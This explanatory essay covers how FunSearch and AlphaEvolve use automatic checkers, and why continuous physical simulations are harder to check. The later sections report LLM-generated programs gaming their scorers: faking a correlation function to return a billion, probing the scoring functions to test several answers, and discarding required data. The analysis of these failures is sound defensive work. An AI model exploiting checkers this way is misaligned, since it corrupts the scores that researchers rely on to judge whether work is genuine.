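# Automatic checkers in LLM-driven discovery, and the problem of checking continuous physical systems

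## The argument and the terms it uses

Since 2023, researchers have used large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from very large amounts of text and computer code, to look for new mathematical objects and faster algorithms. A model alone is a poor source of either, because it produces wrong answers as fluently as right ones. The searches that succeeded paired the model with an automatic checker, an ordinary program that tests each of the model's proposals and returns a verdict or a score. The two best-known systems of this kind are Google DeepMind's FunSearch and its successor, AlphaEvolve. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, and the white paper *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor. On a set of more than 50 open mathematical problems,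 AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time.

A common explanation for the success of LLM-driven discovery in mathematics and computing is that a program can test each proposal exactly and with little computation, so the model can guess. By this account, the method should work poorly for fluids, plasmas, the weather and other physical systems that change continuously, because they allow no such test.

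### The propose-and-check loop

Take the problem of fitting eleven regular hexagons with sides of length 1 into the smallest possible outer hexagon. A person writes the checker and supplies a first solution, which may be very bad. From then on the system runs by itself:

1. It picks a few of the better programs found so far and copies them into a prompt for the language model.
2. The model writes a new program meant to improve on them.
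3. The checker runs the program, which prints a position and an angle for each of the eleven hexagons. If two of them overlap, or one sticks out, the checker rejects the arrangement. Otherwise the score is the side of the outer hexagon, and smaller is better.
4. The program and its score go into a database, from which the next prompt draws.

A *candidate* is anything the model has proposed that nobody has checked yet, such as a program, a formula, a design or a packing. Many papers call the *checker* an evaluator or a verifier. The loop can make progress even if the model is not often right. Romera-Paredes and colleagues regard their model as a source of varied programs "with occasionally interesting ideas". Small improvements in these programs add up because the database keeps them and later prompts build on them.

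### How a checker can be wrong

A checker can reject a correct candidate or accept a wrong one. The second error is a *false acceptance*, and a checker that never makes it is *sound*. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of discovery with AI, uses r for the chance that a correct candidate passes and δ for the rate at which wrong candidates pass. For a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, r is 1 and δ is 0. For a simulation or laboratory test of a proposed molecule, r may be below 1 and δ may be above 0. Some scientific hypotheses cannot feasibly be checked, because the check would take years or require an instrument that nobody has built.

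Soundness is relative to the question as written. Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot check whether that statement captures what the mathematician meant. In *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, Li (2026) similarly argues that passing tests supports the claim that a program meets the stated constraints, but does not by itself support a claim about the empirical world.

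False acceptances also occur in mathematics, typically where a checker samples something continuous. Suppose a problem asks for a function that is never negative between 0 and 1, and the checker tests only 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function (x − 0.32)(x − 0.38) passes at all of these points but is negative between 0.32 and 0.38. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which describes the use of AlphaEvolve on many mathematical problems, reports that the system found and used loopholes of this sort, where a checker tested a condition at separate points instead of over the whole range.

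### Continuous systems, solvers and discretisation

Two numbers fix the state of a pendulum at any moment: its angle θ from the vertical and the rate ω at which that angle is changing. Both vary smoothly, and differential equations, which relate quantities to their own rates of change, govern them:

dθ/dt = ω,  dω/dt = −(g/L) sin θ

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity and L is the length of the pendulum. A *continuous dynamical system* is a system whose state changes continuously over time according to equations of this type, and a *trajectory* is the path its state follows from a given starting point.

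Most such systems have no simple formula for their trajectory, so a *solver*, a program that computes an approximate solution, has to calculate it in steps. The simplest solver assumes that the rates of change stay constant for a short interval, uses them to update the state, then recalculates the rates. For example, if a pendulum one metre long starts from rest at 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), the solver still gives an angle of 0.2 after one step of 0.1 seconds, because the pendulum had no speed when the step began. The true angle is about 0.190. Two steps of 0.05 seconds give 0.195, which halves the error. Replacing continuous time with finite steps is called *discretisation*. Smaller steps reduce the error but require more computing.

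For heat in a metal rod, the state now varies over space as well as time. It is the temperature u at every point x along the rod, and it satisfies ∂u/∂t = α ∂²u/∂x², where α measures how readily the metal conducts heat. A solver stores the temperature at perhaps a hundred points and updates each one from its neighbours, so it cannot represent anything narrower than the gap between two points. This causes little error for heat, because conduction smooths out narrow bumps. Turbulent flow is irregular and has eddies of many sizes, and the small eddies take energy from the large ones. A coarse simulation therefore has to add a formula that approximates the effect of the eddies it cannot resolve. *Unknown Unknowns* (Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues, 2026), a review of how models in physics go wrong, lists discretisation, finite resolution and these approximate formulas as numerical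 sources of error.

*Ground truth* means the correct answer against which a checker judges a candidate. For the pendulum, it could mean the exact solution of the equations above or what a real pendulum does, with air resistance and friction in the hinge. Simulation scientists call the comparison with the equations *verification* and the comparison with the real system *validation*.

### The argument in four premises

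With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Most of what a language model proposes for a hard open problem is wrong, or no better than what people already have.
2. Discovery by this route therefore needs a filter that is cheap enough to apply to every candidate, works without a person, and is reliable enough that what passes is worth having.
3. Mathematics and computing supply such a filter.
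4. Continuous physical systems do not, because simulations are approximate and offer no clear ground truth.

Therefore, systems like FunSearch and AlphaEvolve succeed in mathematics and computing and have difficulty with continuous physics. This conclusion attributes the difference between the fields to their checkers, so it would be false if something else caused the difference, even if all four premises were true.

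Romera-Paredes and colleagues provide evidence for the first premise. On their hardest problem, a search for a record-sized set of points in eight dimensions, only four of 140 complete runs of FunSearch found the record. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) also assumes that valid solutions to challenging problems are rare, and it supports the second premise by raising the concern that models can produce candidates faster than experts can review them. FunSearch's results, for example, took on the order of a million samples from the model, and a mathematician who spent one minute on each would need about eight years of full-time work.

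The classic statement of the third premise is in the FunSearch paper, which observes that many problems in the mathematical sciences are "easy to evaluate" while being "hard to solve". The standard examples are NP-complete problems, where a computer can check a proposed answer quickly but nobody knows a quick way to find one. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) calls this difference in difficulty the "generator-verifier gap" and introduces HorizonMath, a benchmark of problems that have it.

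### Where different authors draw the line

The fourth premise is harder to attribute to anyone in exactly that form. Novikov and colleagues describe automated evaluation as both AlphaEvolve's key advantage and its main limitation, since it excludes tasks that need manual experiments. They mention the natural sciences, where "only some experiments can be simulated or automated". This limitation doesn't rule out simulation. In their white paper, AlphaEvolve evolved a rule for assigning jobs to machines using scores from a simulator of Google's data centres. Google then put the rule into service and measured an average recovery of 0.7% of its computing resources. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns*, a guide for AlphaEvolve's users, also lists estimates from simulation among the acceptable kinds of score.

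Cruz-Martinez and colleagues, who are physicists, come closer to the premise. They write that AlphaEvolve has excelled where the evaluator is unambiguous, but that in physics the evaluator "is rarely as clean as a mathematical bound", because a simulation is itself a model and its errors pass unnoticed into the result. A simulation can also mislead in a more basic way. In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that simulation code written by language models can run without error and still solve different equations from the ones intended.

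In biomedicine, the objection is mostly that testing takes too much time and money. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate costs almost nothing, with laboratory work, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. A cheaper or faster test would partly answer this objection, but it would not answer the physicists' objection if the test were a simulation with the wrong physics.

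In *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of systems that automate research, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) rank the available checks on eight levels, according to whether passing entails that the claim is true and how hard it is to pass without establishing the claim. Proof checkers rank first, executable tests second, simulators and physical instruments third, and a language model's opinion of its own work last. They note that at the third level a wrong mechanism can produce a correct number. But they also count parts of physical science among the strongest counter-examples to the claim that checking is an unsolved problem, because simulators, conservation laws and instruments supply a ground truth when the target is an equation or a quantity that a computer can grade. They therefore accept the ranking behind premises 3 and 4 but reject the unqualified "do not" in premise 4.

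### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei gave the best-known general statement of the idea in the essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). Some tasks, such as solving a Sudoku, are far easier to check than to do. Others, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as much effort to check as to do. Some are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Verifier's law holds that the ease of training an AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei defines "verifiable" by five conditions.

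The table applies them to two tasks. One is the hexagon packing, which Wei uses as an example and takes to meet all five. The other, from turbulent flow, is to find a wall texture that lowers the friction of water in a pipe, with a simulation as the checker.

| Condition | Meaning | Packing eleven hexagons | Lowering friction in a turbulent flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Met: a valid packing in a smaller hexagon is better | Partly met: everyone wants less friction, but simulations on different grids may rank two textures differently |
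| Speed | Checking takes a few seconds | Met: there are only 55 pairs of hexagons to test for overlap | Not met if the simulation resolves the smallest eddies; coarser ones are quicker and less accurate |
| Scale | Many solutions can go through at once | Met | Met, given enough processors |
| Low noise | The result follows the quality of the solution closely | Met: the same coordinates always give the same score | Partly met: averages over a finite time fluctuate, and the grid adds an error that repetition does not remove |
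| Continuous reward | It is easy to rank many solutions | Met: the score is a length | Met: the score is a force |

Speed is the clearest failure in the last column. The computation needed for a fully resolved simulation of turbulence grows roughly as the cube of the Reynolds number, which measures a fluid's momentum relative to its viscosity. Simulating the same fluid moving ten times as fast through the same pipe therefore takes about a thousand times as much computation. But the pipe easily meets the fifth condition, and does so better than a formal proof, because a proof checker returns only yes or no.

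Wei's law is about training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Wei explains the law by arguing that fast, accurate scores let a network learn the most from each adjustment. *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science*, a post on Dwarkesh Patel's website, applies this explanation to research. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) Models have improved fastest in coding and mathematics, where attempts can be checked quickly, whereas scientists have sometimes taken decades or centuries to determine whether a theory was right.

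FunSearch uses its checker differently. Its model is frozen, and the checker's scores only determine which programs reach the next prompt. The search stores its progress in the database, and that progress concerns one problem. The four premises are mainly about this second use, which has different requirements. According to Romera-Paredes and colleagues, FunSearch in 2023 needed an efficient evaluator, a score that measures degrees of improvement, and a program skeleton with one part left open for the model to fill in. They placed the search for formal proofs outside its scope because it lacks a graded score, even though proof checkers are as sound as any checker can be.

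A checker used for search can also be slower than one used for training. Wei asks for a verdict within seconds, but AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples where FunSearch needed millions, and Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to use about 100 hours of computing to evaluate a single candidate. That is enough for many simulations that would be far too slow to provide a training signal. The two uses may not stay separate, since Novikov and colleagues describe training future models on the results of the search as a natural next step.

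## How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve check a candidate

The third premise of the argument is that candidates in mathematics and computing can be filtered reliably and with little compute. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve filter candidates with a function, usually named *evaluate*, that a person writes before the search begins. A good score from this function amounts to a proof on some problems, but is only a test result or a measurement on others.

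### One round of FunSearch

The user of FunSearch writes the program skeleton and leaves one function in it for the model to improve. In the search for cap sets, which are sets of points with no three in a line, the skeleton builds a set one point at a time, always adding the point with the highest priority among those that the rules still allow. The model writes only the function that assigns the priorities. Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe a round as follows:

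1. The program database picks one of its *islands*, which are separate populations of programs that evolve side by side.
2. It draws two programs from that island and copies them into the prompt as version 0 and version 1, with the better one last. Below them it puts the heading of an empty version 2.
3. The model fills in version 2.
4. An evaluator runs the new program on several inputs, for example several dimensions, and combines the scores, typically by taking their mean. It discards any program that exceeds the limits on time or memory or gives an invalid output.
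5. A program that survives goes back to the island from which its two predecessors came.

Selection takes place in step 2. The database groups programs that have the same score on every input into clusters, and it picks cluster *i* with probability

P(i) = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

where s_i is the cluster's score and T is a number called the temperature. A cluster that scores T points more than another therefore comes up about 2.7 times as often. Within the cluster, shorter programs have the better chance. Every four hours the database empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each of them from the best program of a surviving island, so a population that has got stuck does not use up the whole run. A typical experiment kept 15 copies of the model busy writing programs and 150 ordinary processors busy checking them.

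### What AlphaEvolve changed

AlphaEvolve keeps this loop and enlarges most of its parts. The user marks the blocks of code that may change, and these can make up an entire file. The model returns a list of edits, each consisting of a passage to find and a passage to put in its place. Novikov and colleagues used two models together, a fast one (Gemini 2.0 Flash) to produce many ideas and a stronger one (Gemini 2.0 Pro) for occasional better ones. They compare the two systems along these lines:

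| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that evolves | One function of up to 10–20 lines | A whole file of up to hundreds of lines |
| Samples from the model | Millions | Thousands |
| Time to evaluate a candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, in parallel, on specialised chips |
| Scores | One | Several at once |
| Contents of the prompt | Earlier programs | Earlier programs with their results, instructions, research papers |

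To measure what the evolutionary part contributes, the team removed it and gave the model the same starting program every time. The results were clearly worse on both problems in this comparison.

A slow check does not have to run on every candidate. An *evaluation cascade* runs each new program on small, easy test cases first and moves on to harder ones only if the program does well enough. Suppose the full test takes an hour and a one-second test removes nine candidates in ten. Testing 1,000 candidates then takes about 100 hours of computing instead of 1,000. The short test may reject a good candidate, but it cannot cause a false acceptance, because every candidate that survives it must still pass the full test.

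Google now sells AlphaEvolve as a service, and Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* recommends three gates. The first checks for syntax errors and security violations without running the code. A program that fails there gets a huge penalty, such as minus one trillion, and skips the remaining gates. The second runs the program in an isolated environment and counts how many functional tests it passes. The third measures performance. AlphaEvolve receives an overall score, the separate scores behind it, and a text description of any failures, which goes into later prompts. The second gate gives partial credit so that the search can repair a broken program step by step, which means that a rising score does not by itself show that a program is correct.

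For most mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve ran in *search mode*, where it evolves search procedures rather than programs that directly describe a packing or a set of points. Each procedure receives the best object found so far and has a fixed time to find a better one (1,000 seconds in the white paper's example). Its score is the score of the best object it finds. Calling a language model is slow compared with scoring a packing, but in this mode a single call can start a search through millions of packings. The final record often comes from a chain of procedures, in which early ones make large gains from a poor start and later ones make small improvements. The checker examines only the final object, so the procedures don't have to be trustworthy. The drawback is that the programs are hard to interpret.

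### A cap set in eight dimensions

A cap set is a set of vectors with entries 0, 1 or 2 in which no three different vectors add up to zero modulo 3, meaning that every entry of their sum is divisible by 3. In eight dimensions there are 3⁸ = 6,561 vectors to choose from. Mathematicians know the size of the largest cap set only up to six dimensions. The largest known cap set in eight dimensions had 496 vectors until FunSearch found one with 512.

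To check such a set, take any two of its vectors, x and y. Exactly one vector z completes the line through them, namely z = −(x + y) modulo 3. Where x and y have the same entry, z has that entry too, and where they differ, z has the remaining value. For example,

x = (0, 1, 2, 2, 0, 0, 1, 1)
y = (0, 2, 2, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0)
z = (0, 0, 2, 0, 0, 2, 1, 2)

If the third point z belongs to the set, the set is not a cap set. The 512 vectors form 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 pairs, so the checker computes 130,816 third points and looks up each one in the set. A laptop does this in well under a second. The checker tests every pair and uses only whole numbers, so there is no rounding. A set that passes therefore proves that a cap set of size 512 exists, even if the model that suggested it is unreliable.

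As it builds a cap set, FunSearch's skeleton never adds a vector that would complete a line, so a poor priority function can produce a small cap set but not an invalid one. The score is therefore just the number of vectors in the set.

The program was also short enough to read, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues simplified it by hand into an explicit construction. In a related search, they noticed that a program treated its twelve coordinates as four groups of three. Cycling the three coordinates within any group left the set it built unchanged, so they restricted the next search to sets with symmetries of this kind. This helped raise the lower bound on the *capacity*, the rate at which the largest cap set grows with each added dimension, from 2.2180 to 2.2202. The best upper bound at the time was 2.756.

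### Multiplying 4 × 4 matrices

The schoolbook method multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 64 multiplications of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. Since a 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, and AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48.

Such a method forms 48 products. Each multiplies a weighted sum of the entries of the matrix A by a weighted sum of the entries of the matrix B. Every entry of the result C is then a weighted sum of the 48 products. Write u, v and w for the three lists of weights. The method is correct if, for every entry p of A, every entry q of B and every entry s of C,

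Σ u(t,p) · v(t,q) · w(t,s) = T(p,q,s)

where the sum runs over the 48 products t. The target T(p,q,s) is 1 if the definition of matrix multiplication puts the product of p and q into s, and 0 otherwise. The product of the top left entries of A and B, for instance, has to appear exactly once in the top left entry of C and nowhere else. With 16 entries in each matrix there are 16³ = 4,096 equations, of which 64 have the target 1 and 4,032 the target 0. If all of them hold, the method works for all matrices, although nobody has tried it on any.

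To find the weights, AlphaEvolve evolved a numerical program that starts from random decimal numbers and adjusts them little by little until the equations nearly hold. The equations must hold exactly, so Novikov and colleagues rounded every weight to the nearest whole or half number before evaluating the candidate, which failed if the rounded weights did not satisfy every equation. A program scored well if it reached a low number of multiplications from many random starts. Across 54 matrix sizes, AlphaEvolve matched the best known number of multiplications on 38, improved it on 14 and fell short on two.

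The 48-multiplication method used complex numbers, so Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, doubted that it had much practical value. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications, so for real matrices the true count would lie somewhere between 50 and 144. Within weeks, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, gave a version without complex numbers. They used the identity (UAV⁻¹)(VBW⁻¹) = U(AB)W⁻¹, which holds for any invertible matrices U, V and W. Each choice of U, V and W turns a correct method into another correct method with the same number of multiplications, and one choice made all the weights rational. The new version works wherever one can divide by 2. Dumas and colleagues also mention an earlier announcement of a similar result.

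The 4,096 equations assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so two methods that both satisfy the equations can build up different rounding errors. A checker that tests only the equations would accept both. In *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026) later presented a 48-multiplication variant whose guaranteed limit on the error grows roughly as n^2.335 with the matrix size n, compared with n^2.628 for their first version. The variant needs somewhat more additions and scalings.

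### A function on the real line

Cap sets and tables of weights are finite objects, so a computer can check them. The autocorrelation inequality is closer to physics because it concerns functions of a continuous variable. It is Problem 6.2 in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, in which Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems.

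Take a function f that is never negative and is zero outside the interval from −1/4 to 1/4. Its autoconvolution is

(f∗f)(t) = ∫ f(t − x) f(x) dx

The problem asks for the largest constant C such that the maximum of f∗f is at least C times (∫ f)² for every function f. For any f, the ratio of this maximum to (∫ f)² is an upper bound on C, so improving the bound means finding a function with a smaller ratio.

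For a general function, finding the maximum means looking at infinitely many values of t, and a checker that samples some of them can miss the peak. The team allowed only step functions, which divide the interval into n equal pieces and are constant on each. Let the heights be a₁, …, aₙ and the width of a piece h = 1/(2n). When t varies, the overlap between two pieces grows and shrinks at a constant rate, so f∗f consists of straight segments that meet at multiples of h. A straight segment is highest at one of its ends. The maximum of f∗f is therefore the largest of its values at the 2n − 1 interior corners, and the ratio is

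2n · max over k of (Σ aᵢaⱼ with i + j = k) / (a₁ + … + aₙ)²

For example, two pieces with heights 2 and 1 give the sums 2 × 2 = 4, 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4, and 1 × 1 = 1. The largest sum is 4 and the total height is 3, so the ratio is 4 × 4 / 9 = 16/9, or about 1.778. This arithmetic proves that C is at most 16/9, which is a tighter bound than the 2 given by a constant function.

Mathematicians once conjectured that the best possible value was π/2, about 1.571, which a smooth formula attains, but a step function with ten pieces can do better. AlphaEvolve lowered the best known bound from 1.50992 to 1.5053, and later to 1.5032 after its users told it about a published method for adjusting the heights. A computer stores the heights as fractions whose denominators are powers of two, so the checker can calculate the ratio without rounding if a mathematician wants certainty.

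A computer can thus do an exact check of a continuous object when the object has a finite description and the claim about it comes down to finitely many comparisons. The description can be long. For a related inequality, AlphaEvolve's best function has 50,000 pieces, and computing its autoconvolution takes about 2.5 billion multiplications, which is feasible. Restricting the search to step functions may exclude the ideal function, but the results are still correct because the inequality has to hold for step functions too. In a fluid simulation, by contrast, discretisation puts an error into the answer. On another problem of this family, the team let AlphaEvolve propose arbitrary functions and integrated them numerically, and the search found functions that exploited the integration errors.

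Some problems need a proof as well as a numerical check. One is finding the *kissing number*, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. AlphaEvolve places the spheres with decimal coordinates, and the checker adds up the overlaps. Rounding may keep the total slightly above zero, but once it is below about 10⁻²⁰, a simple mathematical argument shows that an exact arrangement exists nearby. In eleven dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record.

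### Tests and measurements in computing

The results in computing rely on a wider mix of checks. FunSearch evolved rules for *online bin packing*, in which items arrive one at a time and each must be placed in a bin before the next arrives, using as few bins as possible. The checker can count exactly how many bins a rule uses on a given list of items, but this doesn't show that the rule will do well on other lists, so Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested it on held-out data. On lists of 100,000 items, a standard rule called best fit exceeded a theoretical minimum number of bins by 3.79%, while FunSearch's rule exceeded it by 0.03%. This is good evidence that the rule does well on lists of the same kind, though it doesn't prove that it does well on all lists.

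Novikov and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to speed up software at Google. In one task, it looked for a better rule for splitting up large matrix multiplications on Google's own chips. The checker ran each candidate on real chips and timed it. The search used half of the matrix sizes, and the other half were used to test the result, which was 23% faster on average than the rule Google's experts had designed. Candidates could change only how the work was divided, not the calculation itself, so they could not produce wrong answers. The score is a physical measurement, and it works well as a check because each run is short and the chip being timed is the one whose speed matters.

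AlphaEvolve also rewrote low-level code for attention, a central operation in language models, and made it 32% faster. During the search, the checker compared each new version with the original on random inputs. This test was not sound, because it could miss an error that appears only on rare inputs, so human experts had to confirm at the end that the final version was correct for all inputs. Premise 3 therefore holds exactly for the mathematical constructions but only approximately for the engineering.

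### Results and cost on 67 problems

Davis also complained that the white paper described only the problems on which AlphaEvolve had set a record, and said little about the human time and computing behind them. Georgiev and colleagues addressed much of this in the later study, which describes every problem they tried, including those they attempted only briefly. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution in most cases, improved on it in several, and failed to reach it in others. The examples below show how much the results could depend on a hint.

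| Problem | Best known before | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation inequality (smaller is better) | 1.50992 | 1.5032, after a hint about method |
| Related inequality with 50,000 pieces (larger is better) | 0.8892, then 0.9016 by other researchers during the study | 0.961 |
| Difference bases: few whole numbers whose differences cover 1 to n (smaller is better) | 2.6571 | No improvement alone; 2.6390 after seeing code for a classical construction |
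| Nikodym sets in a plane with q² points, q a square (smaller is better) | About q² − q^(3/2) | Clearly worse alone; matched after learning that this size was possible |
| Overlapping thin triangles to cover little area, one rule for every number of triangles | Keich's construction | Worse for large numbers until the prompt suggested Keich's construction |

The team found that AlphaEvolve does best where a smooth score lets it improve in small steps. They judged it good at finding results that were within reach of known ideas but that nobody had had time to work out, and probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. In their experience, experts in the field always got much better results from it than users without that knowledge.

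The least expensive way to beat the old record for the autocorrelation inequality was to use a small model many times, which cost a few US dollars in model calls. The small model needed about twice as many calls as a large one, at a fifteenth to a thirtieth of the price. However, the small model never reached the most elaborate constructions on the harder problem of Nikodym sets. Running more processors in parallel brought results sooner but raised the total cost.

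These dollar figures exclude human labour. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem. By contrast, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how mathematicians work with AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months finding out which constraints and rewards would steer the system towards valid solutions. Both can be true, since writing a checker for an established problem is easier than working out what to ask. The loop itself is no longer scarce, since *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems.

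### Valid constructions and optimal ones

When a checker accepts a construction, it proves that the construction exists, but not that it is the best possible. The cap set of 512 vectors shows that the maximum in eight dimensions is at least 512, but a larger one may exist. In eleven dimensions, the kissing number is at least 593, and the best proved upper bound in the study is 868. For the autocorrelation constant, the known range after AlphaEvolve's work runs from 1.28 to 1.5032. Improving the opposite bound requires an argument that covers every possible object, but AlphaEvolve's designers built it to find examples. When a search stops improving, that is weak evidence that it has reached the optimum.

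The same limit applies to a formula meant to hold in infinitely many cases. In what the study calls *generalizer mode*, AlphaEvolve writes one program for all sizes of a problem, and the checker runs it on a range of sizes. The team used this mode to look for small Kakeya sets over finite fields. Such a set lies in a grid of p^d points, with arithmetic modulo a prime p, and contains a line in every direction. The checker can confirm the set's size for many primes, but not for all of them.

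The team combined three systems to study Kakeya sets. AlphaEvolve found a construction, and Deep Think, a reasoning system that works in ordinary mathematical language, derived and proved a formula for its size. The mathematicians compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes. AlphaProof then turned the argument into a formal proof for the checker Lean. In three dimensions, every step worked, and the result was a proof that for every prime p that leaves the remainder 1 when divided by 4, there is a Kakeya set with at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points. This slightly improves the earlier bound.

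Deep Think's proof for four dimensions was too difficult for AlphaProof in 2025. It used elliptic curves, from advanced number theory, and AlphaProof needed every step to rest on results already in Lean's library. The team also could not compare the formula with computed sizes, because it gave the size only up to an error term. They checked the proof by hand, and did the same for the construction in five dimensions.

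## Why a slightly wrong checker fails under heavy search

A checker that passes one in every 1,000 wrong candidates is good enough for a person who tests ten designs, since it will probably reject all the wrong ones. A search through a million candidates needs a much better checker, because if nearly all of them are wrong, this one would pass about 1,000 wrong candidates. The search also uses the checker's scores to decide what to try next, which can lead it toward more candidates that the checker wrongly passes.

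### Right and wrong acceptances

Suppose that one candidate in 100,000 is right and the search tries a million, so about 10 are right. If the checker passes all 10 and also passes one in 1,000 of the others, it accepts about 1,010 candidates, and only about 1% of these are right. In general, if p is the share of candidates that are right, and r and δ are again the rates at which right and wrong candidates pass, the share of acceptances that are right is

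p r / (p r + (1 − p) δ)

The number of candidates does not appear in this formula, so trying more of them doesn't by itself make an acceptance less trustworthy. But people run large searches on problems where p is small, and δ must then be even smaller for most acceptances to be right. In this example, δ would have to fall to about one in 100,000, the same as p, for even half of them to be right. A larger search also leaves more wrong acceptances for someone to sort through. A run of 100 candidates would usually produce none, while a run of a million would produce about 1,000.

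A second checker with the same error rate would cut the 1,000 wrong acceptances to about one, and then 10 acceptances in 11 would be right. This works only if the two checkers make independent errors. Two simulations that leave out the same physics will tend to pass the same wrong candidates.

### The winner's score

Most of these searches rank candidates by score. Suppose each score is the candidate's true merit plus an independent, normally distributed error. The largest error averages about 2.5 standard deviations among 100 candidates and about 4.9 among a million. The top-scoring candidate usually has both high merit and a large positive error, so its score overstates its merit.

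The size of the overstatement depends on how much the candidates' true merits differ. If the merits, like the errors, are normally distributed, and both have the same standard deviation, the best score in a million is about 6.9 of those standard deviations above the average. On average, half of that lead is error, so the winner's true merit is about 3.4 standard deviations above average, although the search probably included a candidate at about 4.9. If all the candidates are equally good, the winner's whole lead is error.

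Statisticians know this effect from repeated significance testing. Scoring the winner again on held-out data gives a fair estimate if the error changes from one test to the next, as it does with new lists of items in bin packing. Rescoring doesn't help when a simulation makes the same error every time it runs the same design.

Assuming normal errors is also mild, because it makes very large errors extremely rare. Suppose instead that one candidate in 100,000 triggers a bug that adds 100 standard deviations to its score. Among a million candidates, about ten will trigger the bug, and one of them will almost always win. Real exploits can be this extreme. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) describes a signal-processing task on which the correct answer scores 0.727. One candidate scored 200 million by replacing the library function that calculates correlations with one that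 always returns a billion.

### Searches that learn from the score

These calculations treat the candidates as independent draws. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve build new candidates from old ones that scored well, so one false acceptance can lead to many more. Under FunSearch's selection rule, a cluster of programs whose score is higher than another's by ten times the temperature is chosen about 22,000 times as often. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single exploit with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and spread through the population, making the rest of the search meaningless. The false-acceptance rate therefore depends on the search as well as the checker. A rate measured on ordinary candidates will be too low for those produced after thousands of rounds of feedback.

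In a cloud-scheduling task described in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026), genuine programs scored at most about 0.01, while exploits typically scored above 0.015. One exploit searched the running functions for those that would score it, then tried to use them to test several answers and keep the best. The researchers found the exploits by reading the programs, then discarded every result above 0.015. This cutoff removes the known exploits, but it would also remove a genuine breakthrough.

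Other checkers for computing tasks have failed because they did not test every requirement of the task. In the signal-processing task, the checker did not enforce the output's length, so a candidate that returned only two points scored 0.926. In another task, candidates had to reorder the rows of a table so that a language model could process it with less repeated work. A candidate that discarded the table and returned one constant row many times scored 0.994, while the best valid reordering scored 0.737. Farahbakhsh and colleagues fixed most of these flaws by running each candidate in a separate process, passing only its answer to the checker, and comparing that answer with the original data. They left the signal-processing formula unchanged to keep their scores comparable with earlier work, so a signal that is too smooth can still score higher than the correct one. Premise 3 therefore depends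 on how carefully the checker is written, even where an exact check is possible.

### Solar panels in mid-air

*Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (Brenner, Dorfman and Platt, 2026) describes the same problem in a physical simulation. A flat solar panel on a roof in Boston collects little energy in the early morning and late afternoon because sunlight strikes it at a shallow angle. In 2012, Bernardi and colleagues showed through calculations and experiments that panels arranged in three dimensions can collect several times more energy from the same patch of roof. Brenner and colleagues used a language model to look for better arrangements.

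Their search system, ERA, has a language model rewrite programs, as AlphaEvolve does, but organises the attempts as a tree. Each program returns a list of triangular panels inside a box 20 metres square and 10 metres high. The checker was the 2012 team's simulator, with a few errors in its optics corrected. For every six minutes between sunrise and sunset on 21 June 2011, it did the following:

1. It calculated the direction of the sun.
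2. It divided each panel into small cells and traced a ray from the centre of each cell towards the sun. If the ray hit another panel, the cell was in shadow.
3. It calculated how much of the light each cell absorbed and how much it reflected, given the angle of the sun.
4. It followed the reflected light for one bounce, in case another panel absorbed it.

The score was the total energy collected over the day.

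The first search found designs about four times as good as a flat panel, but they had panels hanging near the top of the box with nothing to hold them up, so that light could pass underneath and reach the panels below. The simulator had no gravity, and no rule required the structure to be in one piece. The paper counts this as a violation of the laws of physics, but a panel that could float would collect light in this way, so even an exact solution of the optical equations would have given these designs a high score. To exclude them, the team added a test that starts from the panels touching the ground and moves from panel to panel through shared corners. If it can't reach every panel, the design gets a heavy penalty.

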